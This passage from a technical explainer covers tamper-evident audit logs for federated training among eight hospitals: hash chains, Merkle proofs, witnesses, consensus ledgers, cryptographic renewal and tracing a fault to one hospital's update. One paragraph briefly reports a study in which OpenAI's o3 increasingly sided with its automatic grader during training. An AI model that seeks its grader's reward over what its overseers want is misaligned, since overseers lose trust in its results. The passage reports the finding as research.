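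Much of the logging is automatic. A few lines of code connect the library to a widely used training program from Hugging Face. The library then logs the start and end of training, each pass through the data, evaluations, saved checkpoints, and settings such as the learning rate and random seed. Staff enter approvals and waivers by hand, with their reasons. These entries go into the same chain as the training events, so nobody can later move an approval to a point before the test it depended on without changing the head.

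The library's verifier takes the location of the file, recomputes the chain from "GENESIS" onwards and returns a pass or a fail, with the number of events it checked and the position of the first mismatch. A pass doesn't rule out tampering unless the auditor also compares the last digest in the file with the correct head, so Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail is too strong. Without that comparison, the file would pass even if someone had deleted its last hundred lines. It would also pass if someone had edited one line and recomputed all the digests after it, which is possible because computing SHA-256 requires no secret.

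*BioFirewall* offers another defence, which is to compute the digests with a secret key. An intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key cannot recompute the chain. This may suit a single company, but it doesn't help the eight hospitals much, because any hospital that checks the chain needs the key and could use it to rewrite the chain.

### Order of entry and lineage

The chain records the order in which entries arrived, which is not the order in which one model grew out of another. Each round adds nine records to the log, eight for the hospitals' updates and one for the combined model. Suppose that in round 57 Hospital C's update happens to arrive just after Hospital F's. The chain links C's record to F's, although C made no use of F's new weights. Both hospitals started from the combined model of round 56. This is why each record has a parents field as well as a link to the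 previous entry. The parent links together make up the lineage:

| Entry | Record | Previous entry | Parent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 | Combined model, round 56 | 503 | Updates in entries 496–503 |
| 507 | Hospital F, round 57 | 506 | Combined model in entry 504 |
| 508 | Hospital C, round 57 | 507 | Combined model in entry 504 |
| 513 | Combined model, round 57 | 512 | Updates in entries 505–512 |

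Over 200 rounds, the 1,800 records contain 3,200 parent links, one for each of the 1,600 hospital updates and eight for each of the 200 combined models.

*AuditWeave* keeps the two kinds of link separate. Each event goes into the chain, and a transformation or decision also lists the earlier events it was based on. The library of Ojewale and colleagues has only the chain, though events about the same model share an identifier, such as a version name, which lets an auditor collect them quickly. The library's format has no field for eight parents, so the hospitals would have to put the parents' digests in the free-form details and agree on how to write them.

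Neither kind of link can replace the other. A parent link in Hospital C's record contains only the digest of the parent's weights, so it would still match if someone changed the parent's test results. The chain covers the whole record, so it would no longer match. If the log had only parent links, someone could also delete the record of an update that the server had received but left out of the average. Nobody would notice, because no later model descends from that update and no remaining record would refer to it.

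A program that checks only the chain will accept any parent link, including one to a model that never existed. The hospitals' verifier should also look up each parent's digest among the earlier entries and confirm that the eight parents of a combined model are submissions from the same round. The parent of each round 1 update is the starting model, whose digest the members have to agree on before training begins.

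### Proving that one record is in the log

Suppose a regulator has the head of the finished log and wants to check only entry 508, Hospital C's record for round 57. With a linear chain, the regulator needs $h_{507}$, the record itself and all 1,292 later records to recompute the digests up to the head. The regulator would therefore see over a thousand records unrelated to the case. The amount of data is manageable here, since the entire log is under 4 MB and an ordinary processor can hash it in a few milliseconds, but it becomes a problem for much larger logs. Crosby and Wallach considered a log of 80 million events, where proving that a randomly chosen event is in a hash chain takes 40 million digests on average, or 800 MB. With a tree of digests, their prototype needed about 3 KB.

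This tree is a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, then hashes neighbouring digests in pairs, then pairs of the results, until a single digest remains, which is the head. If the number of records is not a power of two, the members need a rule for the leftover ones. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, splits the list at the largest power of two below its length, then splits each part in the same way. The hospitals' 1,800 records then form complete trees of 1,024, 512, 256 and 8 records, which a few more hashes join.

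An inclusion proof consists of the digests that the regulator needs to get from one record to the head. For entry 508 there are 11:

| Step | The supplied digest covers entries | The result covers entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 507 | 507–508 |
| 2 | 505–506 | 505–508 |
| 3 | 509–512 | 505–512 |
| 4 | 497–504 | 497–512 |
| 5 | 481–496 | 481–512 |
| 6 | 449–480 | 449–512 |
| 7 | 385–448 | 385–512 |
| 8 | 257–384 | 257–512 |
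| 9 | 1–256 | 1–512 |
| 10 | 513–1,024 | 1–1,024 |
| 11 | 1,025–1,800 | 1–1,800 |

The regulator hashes Hospital C's record, combines the result with the first digest, combines that result with the second, and so on through the last. If the final result equals the head, the record is in the log at position 508, unless whoever made the proof found a collision. The proof is 352 bytes long, and no record in this log needs a longer one. The last eight records need only six digests, because they belong to the smallest tree.

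Laurie and colleagues put a different byte in front of the data depending on whether they are hashing a record or a pair of digests. Otherwise, someone could join the digests of entries 505 and 506, present the resulting 64 bytes as a record, and give a valid inclusion proof for it.

### Proving that a newer log keeps the old entries

An inclusion proof applies to only one version of the log. Suppose the regulator obtained the correct head at the end of round 57, when the log had 513 entries, and returns after round 200. The operator could have built a new tree without Hospital C's record and could still give a correct inclusion proof for every record left in it. The regulator therefore asks for a consistency proof, which shows that the first 513 entries have not changed.

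This proof contains 12 digests, or 384 bytes, the most that any two versions of this log can require. One covers entries 1 to 512 and another covers entry 513. The regulator hashes these two together and should get the old head. The other ten cover entries 514 to 1,800 in blocks, and combining all 12 should give the new head. Since the same two digests go into both calculations, the old entries must be unchanged in the new log. With a linear chain, the regulator would have needed the 1,287 new records.

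*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a routine that uses the two proofs. The client, which here might be a hospital's own software, stores the size and head of the last log it accepted. When it needs a newer record, it asks for the latest head and a consistency proof, and replaces its stored head only if the proof is correct. It then asks for an inclusion proof for the record.

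Adding an entry to a tree takes more work than adding one to a chain, but not enough to matter here. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, including signatures, so it could have built the hospitals' log in about a second.

They also extended the tree to prove that a list of search results is complete. Suppose the regulator wants every record whose test result is below 850 of 1,000 pneumonia cases found. Each digest in the tree comes with the lowest test result among the records below it, and the log hashes this number into the next level up. The operator can leave out branches whose lowest result is 850 or more, and the regulator can use the numbers to confirm that no relevant record is missing. Auditors still have to check that the operator passed the lowest results up the tree correctly. If each number takes two bytes, storage for the tree grows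 by about 6 percent. The members must choose which attributes can be searched this way before the log begins, because they cannot change them later.

A log can also combine the two structures by building a small tree for each round and linking the trees' roots in a chain. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) describes a timestamping service that works like this, and *MathLedger* (2026) uses the same structure to record what a machine learning system has learned. It suits the hospitals because the eight updates in a round are parallel and their order of arrival doesn't matter. An auditor with the head from round 57 could check Hospital C's record with four digests from that round's tree and the head from round 56, a total of 160 bytes. An auditor with only the final head would also need the roots of the 143 later rounds, for a total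 of 4,736 bytes. Storing the heads of all 200 rounds takes 6,400 bytes, so an auditor who expects to check many records should keep them all.

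## Keeping the log's operator from rewriting it

The checks on a chain or a tree work only if the auditor has the correct head. The hospitals get the head from the server company, which runs the log and is also a party to the dispute about round 120. They therefore need a way to establish the correct head without relying on the company's honesty.

### Rewriting, truncation and split views

Suppose the company tested the combined model from round 120 before releasing it. The model detected only 840 of 1,000 pneumonia cases, and the company recorded this in entry 1,080 but released the model anyway. After a missed diagnosis, the company would have a reason to remove the test from the log.

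One option for the company is to remove the test result from entry 1,080 and recompute the digests of entries 1,080 to 1,800. At the 22 microseconds per event that *AuditWeave* reports for its own software, recomputing these 721 digests takes about 16 milliseconds. The hospitals' signatures remain valid because they don't cover the link to the previous entry. Once the company signs its own parts again, every check inside the log passes. The company still cannot change Hospital C's record without the hospital's key, but it can delete that record or alter its own records.

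The company can also cut off the end of the log. If an investigator asks for a copy on the evening of round 120, the company can hand over only the first 1,079 entries, which form a valid log of a round still in progress.

The operator can also show different logs to different readers, which is called a split view. From entry 1,080 onwards, the company shows the hospitals a log that includes the test result and the regulator a log that omits it. Both logs pass every consistency proof because the company never alters an entry in either. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, point out that an operator can always do this if each reader communicates only with the operator.

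*BioFirewall* acknowledges that, in its current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and could truncate the log or rewrite it from any point. The chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without that control. *AuditWeave* caught every change in 2,000 random trials of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, but the trials did not include recomputing the rest of the chain after a change. Its threat model excludes anyone who controls the storage and recomputes the chain. Both papers recommend publishing the head outside the operator's control. *BioFirewall* has a software hook for this but runs no such service, and *AuditWeave* leaves it to future work.

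### Signed heads and anchors

The easiest protection is for the hospitals to keep the receipts the company has already signed. Hospital C's receipt for round 57 contains the digest of entry 507, so it commits the company to every entry up to that one, as well as to Hospital C's own record. The first hospital to submit in round 121 gets a receipt containing the digest of entry 1,080. If the company later removes the test result, the digest in that receipt will no longer match the log, and the company's signature will prove that it once presented a different log.

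The company can make the log safer still by signing the head and the number of entries at the end of every round and sending them to all eight hospitals. A signed head is about 100 bytes, so each hospital stores 20 KB over the whole project. An investigator who gets these heads from one honest hospital can detect any rewriting or truncation of the entries they cover. Only the entries added since the last head, at most nine, can be changed or removed without detection.

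A split view goes unnoticed until the hospitals compare their heads. Eight hospitals can do this easily, with each sending its head to the other seven in 56 short messages per round. Two different heads for the same number of entries, both with the company's signature, are proof of fraud. This exchange of heads, known as gossip, has been much harder on the open internet. Meiklejohn and colleagues found almost no use of it there in 2020, which they attributed to proposals that required changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain.

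Signed heads are little help to a regulator who arrives a year later and suspects that the company and the hospitals have agreed to rewrite the log, because the company could sign 200 new heads in an afternoon. Anchoring prevents this by placing the head somewhere none of them can alter it, such as a newspaper, a public blockchain, an independent timestamping service or another organisation's log. A head printed on Monday fixes every entry before it, even if all eight hospitals and the company later work together. If the hospitals complete one round a day and anchor once a week, up to 63 recent entries could still be rewritten.

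The regulator has to trust the place that holds the anchor. A timestamping service signs its statements with a key, and anyone who steals that key can forge backdated timestamps, as Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) warn in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. An anchor printed in a newspaper doesn't depend on a key, so a forger would have to replace the copies in many libraries.

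Even with anchoring, the company could maintain a split view by anchoring the heads of both its logs, because nobody could tell from two random-looking digests that they belong to the same project. The hospitals should therefore agree in advance on a single place to anchor the log, a schedule and a label. Anyone who then finds two different heads with the same label and date knows that something is wrong.

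### Witnesses

With signed heads and anchors, the hospitals may discover a false head only after somebody has relied on it. Witnesses can stop it earlier. A witness is an independent party that signs a new head after checking that it extends the last one, and readers reject any head with too few witness signatures. Syta and colleagues explain that an attacker trying to deceive a reader needs the keys of both the operator and enough witnesses, or must show the false statement to an honest witness and risk exposure. The signatures accompany the head, so a regulator who already has the witnesses' public keys can check them offline, even if the company controls everything the regulator downloads.

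Syta and colleagues designed CoSi for very large groups. It combines the signatures of 8,000 witnesses into a single signature of roughly 100 bytes in about two seconds. Eight hospitals don't need this and can sign separately. Meiklejohn and colleagues use separate signatures from witnesses that don't communicate with each other, and let each reader decide how many to require and from whom. Their paper proves that this prevents split views if enough witnesses are honest.

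Suppose the eight hospitals act as witnesses for the company's log and readers require $k$ signatures on each head. If two conflicting heads each get $k$ signatures, at least $2k - 8$ hospitals must have signed both, which an honest hospital would never do. A higher $k$ therefore makes a split view harder, but it also lets fewer hospitals block the log by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required | Dishonest hospitals needed for a split view | Refusals that block the log |
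|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |

Six is the only choice in this table that leaves two dishonest hospitals unable to do either.

If readers require six signatures, witnesses also prevent rewriting, as long as no more than three hospitals are dishonest. To prevent truncation as well, the witnesses should date their signatures, and readers should reject heads older than, say, two days. Otherwise the company could give an investigator an old head with six genuine signatures and present it as the latest. Entries are unprotected only until the witnesses sign a head that covers them, and a careful reader doesn't rely on them before then.

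Witnesses check only that new entries have been added without changing earlier ones, so they would sign the log's head even if an entry contained a false test result. A regulator who suspects all eight hospitals needs at least some witnesses from outside the group, such as a university or a patients' organisation.

### A ledger run by consensus

Even with witnesses, the company decides which records to add. It can ignore Hospital C's update, or send different heads to different hospitals so that no head gets six signatures and the log stops. The hospitals can avoid this by running the log themselves. Each keeps a complete copy on its own server, and a record enters the log only after enough servers have agreed on its content and position. If the server that proposes new records misbehaves, the others can replace it.

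How many dishonest hospitals can such a ledger tolerate? Let $N$ be the number of hospitals and $f$ the number that may be dishonest. The dishonest ones may never answer, so the others can wait for at most $N - f$ votes before they accept a record. If two conflicting records each got that many votes, the number of hospitals that voted for both would be at least

$$2(N - f) - N = N - 2f$$

At least one of these must be honest, because an honest hospital refuses to vote for both. This requires $N - 2f > f$, so $N$ must be at least $3f + 1$.

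Tolerating two dishonest hospitals takes at least seven members, and tolerating three takes ten. The eight hospitals can therefore tolerate two, the same number as seven could. If they tried to tolerate three, they could wait for only five votes. Two groups of five out of eight may have just two members in common, and both of those could be dishonest. The three hospitals missing from a vote may be honest ones with slow connections, so the others cannot assume that the silent hospitals are the dishonest ones. VMware documented configurations for its blockchain product that follow the same rule, with 4, 7 or 10 nodes for one, two or three faults.

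With at most two dishonest hospitals, the ledger prevents all three attacks, and an entry is no longer exposed once the hospitals have accepted it. An outsider still needs copies from at least three hospitals to be sure that one comes from an honest member. All eight hospitals together could rewrite the ledger, so anchoring remains worthwhile.

Consensus requires keeping eight servers running continuously and coordinating their software upgrades. For a log of 1,800 records, witnesses and a weekly anchor probably give most of the same protection for much less work. Consensus makes more sense if the members cannot agree on an operator, or expect any operator to refuse some of their records.

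### MELLODDY and Substra

Ten drug companies, including Novartis, Bayer, AstraZeneca and Janssen, took the more expensive route in the MELLODDY project (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery). It began in June 2019 with 17 partners and a budget of €18.4 million (Borfitz, 2019, *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development*). The drug companies paid more than half, and the European Union paid the rest. The project ended on 31 May 2022 (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*).

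The companies trained models to predict the biological activity of small molecules, using data on about 20 million compounds and over 40,000 laboratory tests (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*). They trained the lower layers of a neural network together, and each company kept its own final layers private. After every small batch of data, each company sent a central server its changes to the shared layers, encrypted so that the server could add them up without reading them. The encryption was necessary because anyone who saw one company's changes could tell, with over 90 percent accuracy, whether that company had trained on a given compound.

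The platform used Substra, software developed by the AI company Owkin. Galtier and Marini (2019), in *Substra*, describe a network in which every organisation has an identical copy of a permissioned ledger, one that only approved members can join. The ledger ran on Hyperledger Fabric, an open-source framework, and stored the following:

| Item | What the ledger stored about it |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Name, owner, digests of its description and of the script that opens it, permissions |
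| Data sample | Digest, the datasets it belongs to, whether it is for testing |
| Algorithm | Name, owner, location and digest of its files, permissions |
| Training task | Algorithm, digests of the input and output models, data used and where they are kept, status, permissions, who requested it |
| Test task | Algorithm, model, test data, status, permissions, who requested it |

The ledger did not store the data or the models. A training task's input models serve the same purpose as the parents field in Hospital C's record. The ledger had no separate fields for the random seed or the processor, so repeating a task exactly would depend on what the algorithm's files specified.

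Substra was stricter than the hospitals' log in that a company's machine started a task only after the task had appeared on the ledger and met the permissions for the data and the algorithm. Galtier and Marini conclude that nobody can launch an operation in Substra without leaving a record of it. But each company controlled its own machines and could have trained a model there without Substra.

Accounts differ on who had to approve an entry. Hugo Ceulemans of Janssen, who led the project for the industry, told Borfitz that all other partners had to approve communications between the dispatcher and the ledger. Owkin's *Federated learning in healthcare* (2021) refers instead to a predefined consensus policy. In principle, ten companies can tolerate three dishonest members, but not every permissioned ledger provides this tolerance. According to Chainstack's *About Hyperledger Fabric*, the nodes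 that put Fabric's entries in order used Raft, a protocol that tolerates crashed nodes but not dishonest ones.

It is also unclear whether the companies used the ledger to the end. Owkin wrote in May 2021 that MELLODDY ran on it, and *The Health Care Sector's Experience of Blockchain* describes a permissioned blockchain that logged every operation on the data. But Oldenhof and colleagues write that the part of the platform that assigned tasks could run either centrally or on a ledger, and they do not say which the companies used.

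In the final year the companies trained 219 models or variants, typically making about 20 passes through the data with 50 or 80 batches per pass. With 50 batches, a run has about 1,000 rounds of aggregation. If each round has ten training tasks and one aggregation task, the run has about 11,000 tasks, six times the number of entries in the hospitals' entire log. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies ended up with better models than they could train alone.

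MELLODDY therefore shows that competitors will accept a shared record on this scale, but it did little to test the ledger's resistance to fraud. The risk analysis assumed that every participant would follow the protocol, since a company that sabotaged the model would mostly harm itself. The companies also had confidence in the platform because an outside firm audited it and at least three drug companies had to review every later change to the code. Neither Oldenhof and colleagues nor CORDIS reports a case in which the ledger exposed tampering or settled a dispute.

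Substra has since dropped the ledger. Version 0.34.0 was the last to support it, and the developers archived *hlf-k8s*, the code that set it up, on 5 February 2024. The release notes for the version 0.35.0 documentation list the removal of mentions of the "distributed mode", Substra's name for the ledger option. The developers gave no reason in these notices. Substra now keeps the records in an ordinary database and describes the component that manages it as the "single source of truth". Partners who use Substra therefore depend on whoever runs that database, unless they add signed heads, anchors or witnesses of their own.

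Some of the literature does not reflect the change. *Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care*, a tutorial from June 2026, still presents MELLODDY as a leading example of federated learning on a ledger. Drug companies continue to train models together. Five are running a pilot for antibody drugs and similar products, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

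### Replacing algorithms before they fail

All of these protections rely on hash functions or signatures, and researchers may find a way to break either while the hospitals still need the record. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They do not consider these an immediate threat to the public. The statement names no algorithm, and the companies will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The hospitals therefore cannot tell from the statement whether their own algorithms are affected, and should plan for either hash functions or signatures to fail.

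Suppose somebody breaks the hospitals' signature scheme in 2030, but the hash function remains secure. Anyone can then forge Hospital C's signature on any message. An auditor with an old head can still detect any change to the chain, and many old signatures remain good evidence. If a newspaper printed a head in 2026, every record it covers, including the signatures, existed by then, when nobody could forge a signature.

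Protections that depend on signatures alone fail if the signature scheme is broken. A forger in 2030 could then write a completely different log for 2026, with receipts from the company, six witness signatures and a timestamp from a service that used the same scheme. A ledger run by consensus has the same weakness, because its members sign their votes. Detecting the forgery would require an anchor that needs no signature, such as the digest printed in the newspaper, or old copies that honest members had kept. The printed digest is one of the cheapest protections, but it may outlast the more elaborate ones.

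The hospitals can renew their signatures quickly if they do it before the old signature scheme is broken. Each hospital creates a new pair of keys under a stronger scheme and signs the new public key with its old key, so that the others know whose it is. All eight then sign the current head with their new keys and anchor it. These eight signatures cover the whole log because the head fixes everything before it. After a break, this no longer works, because anyone could forge the old key's signature on a new key. The hospitals can't safely wait for a break to be announced, because the weaknesses described in the joint statement have "always existed" and an attacker may find such a weakness before anyone reports it.

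New signatures don't help if the hash function breaks. Before that happens, the hospitals must rehash the records and model files. They should build a new tree at the same time, and sign and anchor a statement containing both the old head and the new one. Members with backups should recompute the new digests themselves, since the company could otherwise replace a file during the change. Hospital C must also rehash its scans. It can't rehash a scan it has erased, so the old digest remains the only trace of that scan.

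A break in the hash function that allows only collisions would do less damage at first, because replacing an existing file requires finding a second preimage, a different file with the same digest. But a party that secretly learned to make collisions before 2026 could have prepared two files with the same digest, so the hospitals should still renew their digests early.

Hospital C's record lists the algorithm next to each digest, so the same log can hold digests made with old and new algorithms. The members also need a date after which they reject new records that use the old algorithm, or a forger could choose it because it is weaker.

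The obvious candidates for new signatures are the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The joint statement reports that the new weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Schemes designed to resist quantum computers can still be insecure, however. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on.

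The hospitals can reduce the risk by signing every record with both an old scheme and a new one, and accepting it only if both signatures are valid. A forger would then have to break both schemes. ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older scheme. With three signatures per record, the smallest version of ML-DSA would add about 13 MB to the log.

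## Tracing a fault to the update that introduced it

A few months after round 200, a patient at Hospital A turns out to have had pneumonia that the model missed on an X-ray from a portable bedside scanner. A regulator sends an auditor to find out which update caused the mistake. The auditor has a copy of the log, a head signed by the witnesses and access to the stored model files.

### From the deployed model to its record

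The auditor starts at the computer that read the X-ray, rebuilds the manifest from its model files and looks up the root digest in the log. A match with entry 1,800 means Hospital A was running the combined model of round 200. The digest might instead match an older model that Hospital A never replaced, or a quantised copy with its own record. If it matches nothing, somebody changed the model without recording the change, and the auditor has to deal with that first. The auditor also runs the patient's X-ray through the model again. If the model now detects the pneumonia, the fault is probably in the software around it and not in the training.

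The auditor then verifies the log against the head and follows the parents fields back from entry 1,800. In a project with many branches, this excludes every update that the deployed model doesn't descend from. Here, each round built on the previous one and used all eight submissions, so all 1,600 updates are ancestors of the final model. The auditor therefore has to test earlier models to narrow the search.

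### Finding the round

The test results in the log show the drop in round 120, but the parties reported these results themselves, and the drop may have nothing to do with portable scanners. The auditor therefore collects 400 X-rays of confirmed pneumonia, half from portable scanners and half from fixed ones. A model counts as bad if its detection rate is at least 10 percentage points lower on the portable half than on the fixed half. A minimum detection rate would not work, because the earliest models detect few cases of any kind and would fail for lack of training.

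If the fault persists once it has appeared, the auditor can find its first round with the same halving search that locates an altered log entry. The starting model is good and the round 200 model is bad:

| Combined model tested | Result | Rounds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Round 100 | Good | 101–200 |
| Round 150 | Bad | 101–150 |
| Round 125 | Bad | 101–125 |
| Round 112 | Good | 113–125 |
| Round 118 | Good | 119–125 |
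| Round 121 | Bad | 119–121 |
| Round 119 | Good | 120–121 |
| Round 120 | Bad | 120 |

Eight tests are always enough for 200 rounds, because eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^8 = 256$ possibilities. Before each test, the auditor checks the stored file against the digest in its record.

For a model this small, halving saves little time. At 100 images a second, the auditor could run all 400 X-rays through all 200 models in less than 15 minutes and see the whole history. Halving is more useful when each test takes a lot of work, for example because radiologists have to judge the answers by hand.

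### Faults that build up or come and go

Halving gives a misleading answer if the fault builds up gradually. Suppose the gap between portable and fixed scanners grows by 0.2 points per round after round 50. With a limit of 10 points, the search ends at round 100, and with a limit of 15, it ends at round 125, but nothing special happened in either round. The auditor would do better to measure the gap at regular intervals and plot it.

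*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this approach to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers suspected that training made the model more inclined to produce whatever its automatic grader rewards, even when another authority wants the opposite. OpenAI reports that the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on, so no single checkpoint introduced the trait and searching for the first bad one would have been pointless.

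A gradual fault can also take a long time to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. The habit "crept in subtly" and didn't point to a specific change. Comparing versions showed that it was growing, but not why. OpenAI then compared settings and found that a "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with such words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to other settings, and the training data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of it.

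The hospitals could have a similar problem if one of them used an earlier combined model to help label new scans. The fault would then pass through the data as well as the weights. An auditor who followed only the parents fields would miss the path through the data, because those fields list only models.

Other faults come and go. Suppose a bad batch of scans spoils the model in rounds 40 to 60, later training repairs the damage, and the fault returns in round 120. If the halving search finds a good model at round 100, it tests no earlier ones, so it identifies the change at round 120 and misses the one at round 40. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) describes a related case, in which a client introduces a problem that surfaces only five rounds later, when the same client takes part again. If the auditor can't test every model, testing a few from before the suspected round reduces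 the risk of missing an earlier episode.

### Finding the update within the round

The auditor now fetches the eight submissions of round 120, a total of 3.2 GB, and checks each file against the digest that its hospital signed. The auditor then multiplies each file by its recorded share and adds the results, which should give the combined model in entry 1,080. The match may not be exact, because computers round after each addition and adding in a different order can change the last digits. Unless the members fixed the order in advance, the auditor should compare the numbers within a small tolerance rather than compare their digests. A larger difference means the server company combined the files wrongly, as Hospital C alleged. If the combined model is correct, the auditor can examine the submissions themselves.

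Consider a single weight, and suppose that all eight hospitals have equal shares. Seven updates raise the weight by 0.1, and Hospital C's lowers it by 3.0. The average change with and without Hospital C is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.1 - 3.0}{8} = -0.2875 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7 \times 0.1}{7} = 0.1$$

One hospital's update has reversed the direction in which the other seven moved the weight. Leaving out one of those seven instead gives about −0.343, which is even further from 0.1.

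An auditor can learn little about what a model does from one weight out of 100 million, so the auditor builds eight complete models, each without a different hospital's update, and repeats the scanner test on all of them. If the gap disappears only when Hospital C is left out, its update caused the gap. If the gap remains whichever hospital is left out, several hospitals may have the same problem, perhaps because they bought the same scanner. Eight hospitals form only 255 possible groups, so the auditor can try them all.

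This search is possible only because the hospitals kept every submission. In *Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems* (Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao, 2024), each client stores its own model snapshots from every round, so a client under suspicion could claim to have lost the file. Saving only every tenth round would reduce the hospitals' storage from 720 GB to 72 GB. But the search could then narrow the fault only to a block of ten rounds, and only eight of the block's 80 submissions would still exist.

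Attribution is easier with some kinds of model. *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection* (Santin, Skarbovsky and colleagues, 2022) combines decision trees from several organisations into one model, and each tree is labelled with the organisation that trained it. An auditor can therefore see which trees gave a wrong answer and which organisations trained them. Averaging weights loses this information, and an auditor can then recover it only from the stored submissions.

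An auditor without X-rays of known diagnosis could use a method from Gill and colleagues. It runs random images through every client's model and picks the one whose internal activity has the least in common with the others'. In tests with 10 to 50 clients, it always found a single faulty client when all of that client's training labels were wrong. When only 40 percent were wrong, it found that client about 58 percent of the time with one type of network and 87.5 percent with another. Because the method always selects the least typical client, it will pick one even if none is faulty.

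### Why influence does not show intent

Hospital C's −3.0 could come from sabotage, wrong labels, or correct training on unusual images. If Hospital C uses its portable scanner mainly in intensive care, its images show very ill patients lying down, often with tubes across the chest. Training on such images may move the weights in a direction that no other hospital's data would.

Jia, Fang and colleagues encountered this problem in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) when they tried to identify attackers who had made a model misread certain images. They measured how far each client's updates had pushed the model towards the wrong answer on one such image. Some honest clients scored as high as the attackers because they had many training examples with that answer. In the hospitals' case, a screening clinic whose X-rays are nearly all clear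 would push the model towards "clear" on every image. When the researchers used this score alone, they wrongly identified 10 to 16 percent of honest clients as attackers in 13 of 15 experiments.

They therefore added a second score, computed on a random image. The screening clinic would score high on both images, but an attacker would score high only on the misread one. With both scores, the method wrongly flagged at most 3.8 percent of honest clients, and none in 12 of the 15 experiments. It didn't work against attackers who lowered the model's overall accuracy, and careless labelling may well look more like that kind of attack. It also missed 35 percent of the attackers when each misbehaved in only a fifth of the rounds, although such attacks succeeded only 20 percent of the time.

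To learn why Hospital C's update was unusual, the auditor has to look at the hospital's data. The auditor can ask for the images added when the digest of the hospital's image set changed, and have a radiologist reread a sample. Wrong labels would suggest a mistake; otherwise, the patients were probably unusual. Neither finding would settle who is responsible for the harm. The system that Lo and colleagues built for COVID-19 X-rays would help less here because it hashes only a timestamp and the size of the data, so the digest can't confirm that the images a hospital shows an auditor are the ones it used.

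### When the server cannot see single updates

Many projects, including MELLODDY, use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server and reveals only their total. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number for every weight. One hospital adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them. Each masked update looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all eight updates.

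In the example above, the server learns only that the eight changes add up to −2.3, which would also be the total if every hospital had sent −0.2875. The auditor can still test the combined models to find the bad round, but can't leave out one hospital at a time. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) acknowledges this conflict and argues that full anonymity would prevent accountability.

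Secure aggregation also does not guarantee that the server behaves consistently, as *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) points out. To address this, the hospitals can log digests of the masked files and keep the files themselves, so that anyone can add up the files and check the server's total without learning any individual update.

Each hospital can also log a commitment to its unmasked update so that the auditor can inspect the update later. If the auditor traces a fault to round 120, Hospital C can open its commitment, but it may refuse or say that it has deleted the update. The members therefore need to agree before round 1 on how long everyone must keep their unmasked updates, who may demand them and what happens if a hospital refuses. Only the auditor should receive these updates, since the other hospitals were never meant to see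 them.

Hospital C could also commit to a harmless update and submit a different one. If all eight hospitals opened their commitments, the committed updates wouldn't add up to the submitted total, but the auditor wouldn't know who had cheated. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an earlier protocol, ACORN, that addresses this. Each client commits to both its update and its mask, and proves that it combined them correctly and that the update meets agreed limits. The server can detect a client that cheats, although the round may then produce no result.

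*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) proposes a rule for revealing clients' identities in stages. Clients take part anonymously, and two independent servers check that each update is no larger than an agreed limit, without seeing the update itself. If an update fails, a committee can link it to earlier failures by the same client. Only after a set number of failures can another committee help to identify the client, because an oversized update can be an accident. A check like this might have stopped Hospital C's −3.0, but it would not catch harmful updates within the limit. VeilFL never reveals who sent an accepted update, so an auditor who discovered the harm months later could not trace it.

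### Tracing single training samples with FG-Trac

If Hospital C's data are to blame, the auditor will want to know which of its 30,000 scans did the damage. In January 2026, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, presented FG-Trac, software that records how a training program uses each sample. It keeps five logs:

- a digest of the identifier of each person who supplied data
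- whether each sample was for training, validation or testing
- how much attention the model paid to each type of data, such as images or clinical text
- scores for how much each training sample contributed to particular predictions
- times, costs, model versions and other training events

FG-Trac puts all the entries in a Merkle tree and stores only the root on a blockchain. A person whose data went into the model can request the entries about them, with proofs linking those entries to the root. FG-Trac hashes the identifiers without a salt, which leaves them open to guessing.

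Chen and colleagues tested the software on 60,000 small photographs and two sets of brain scans, from 871 and 582 people. The models were about as accurate with it as without it, and every recomputed root matched the one on the blockchain. The costs varied:

| Dataset | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Size of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
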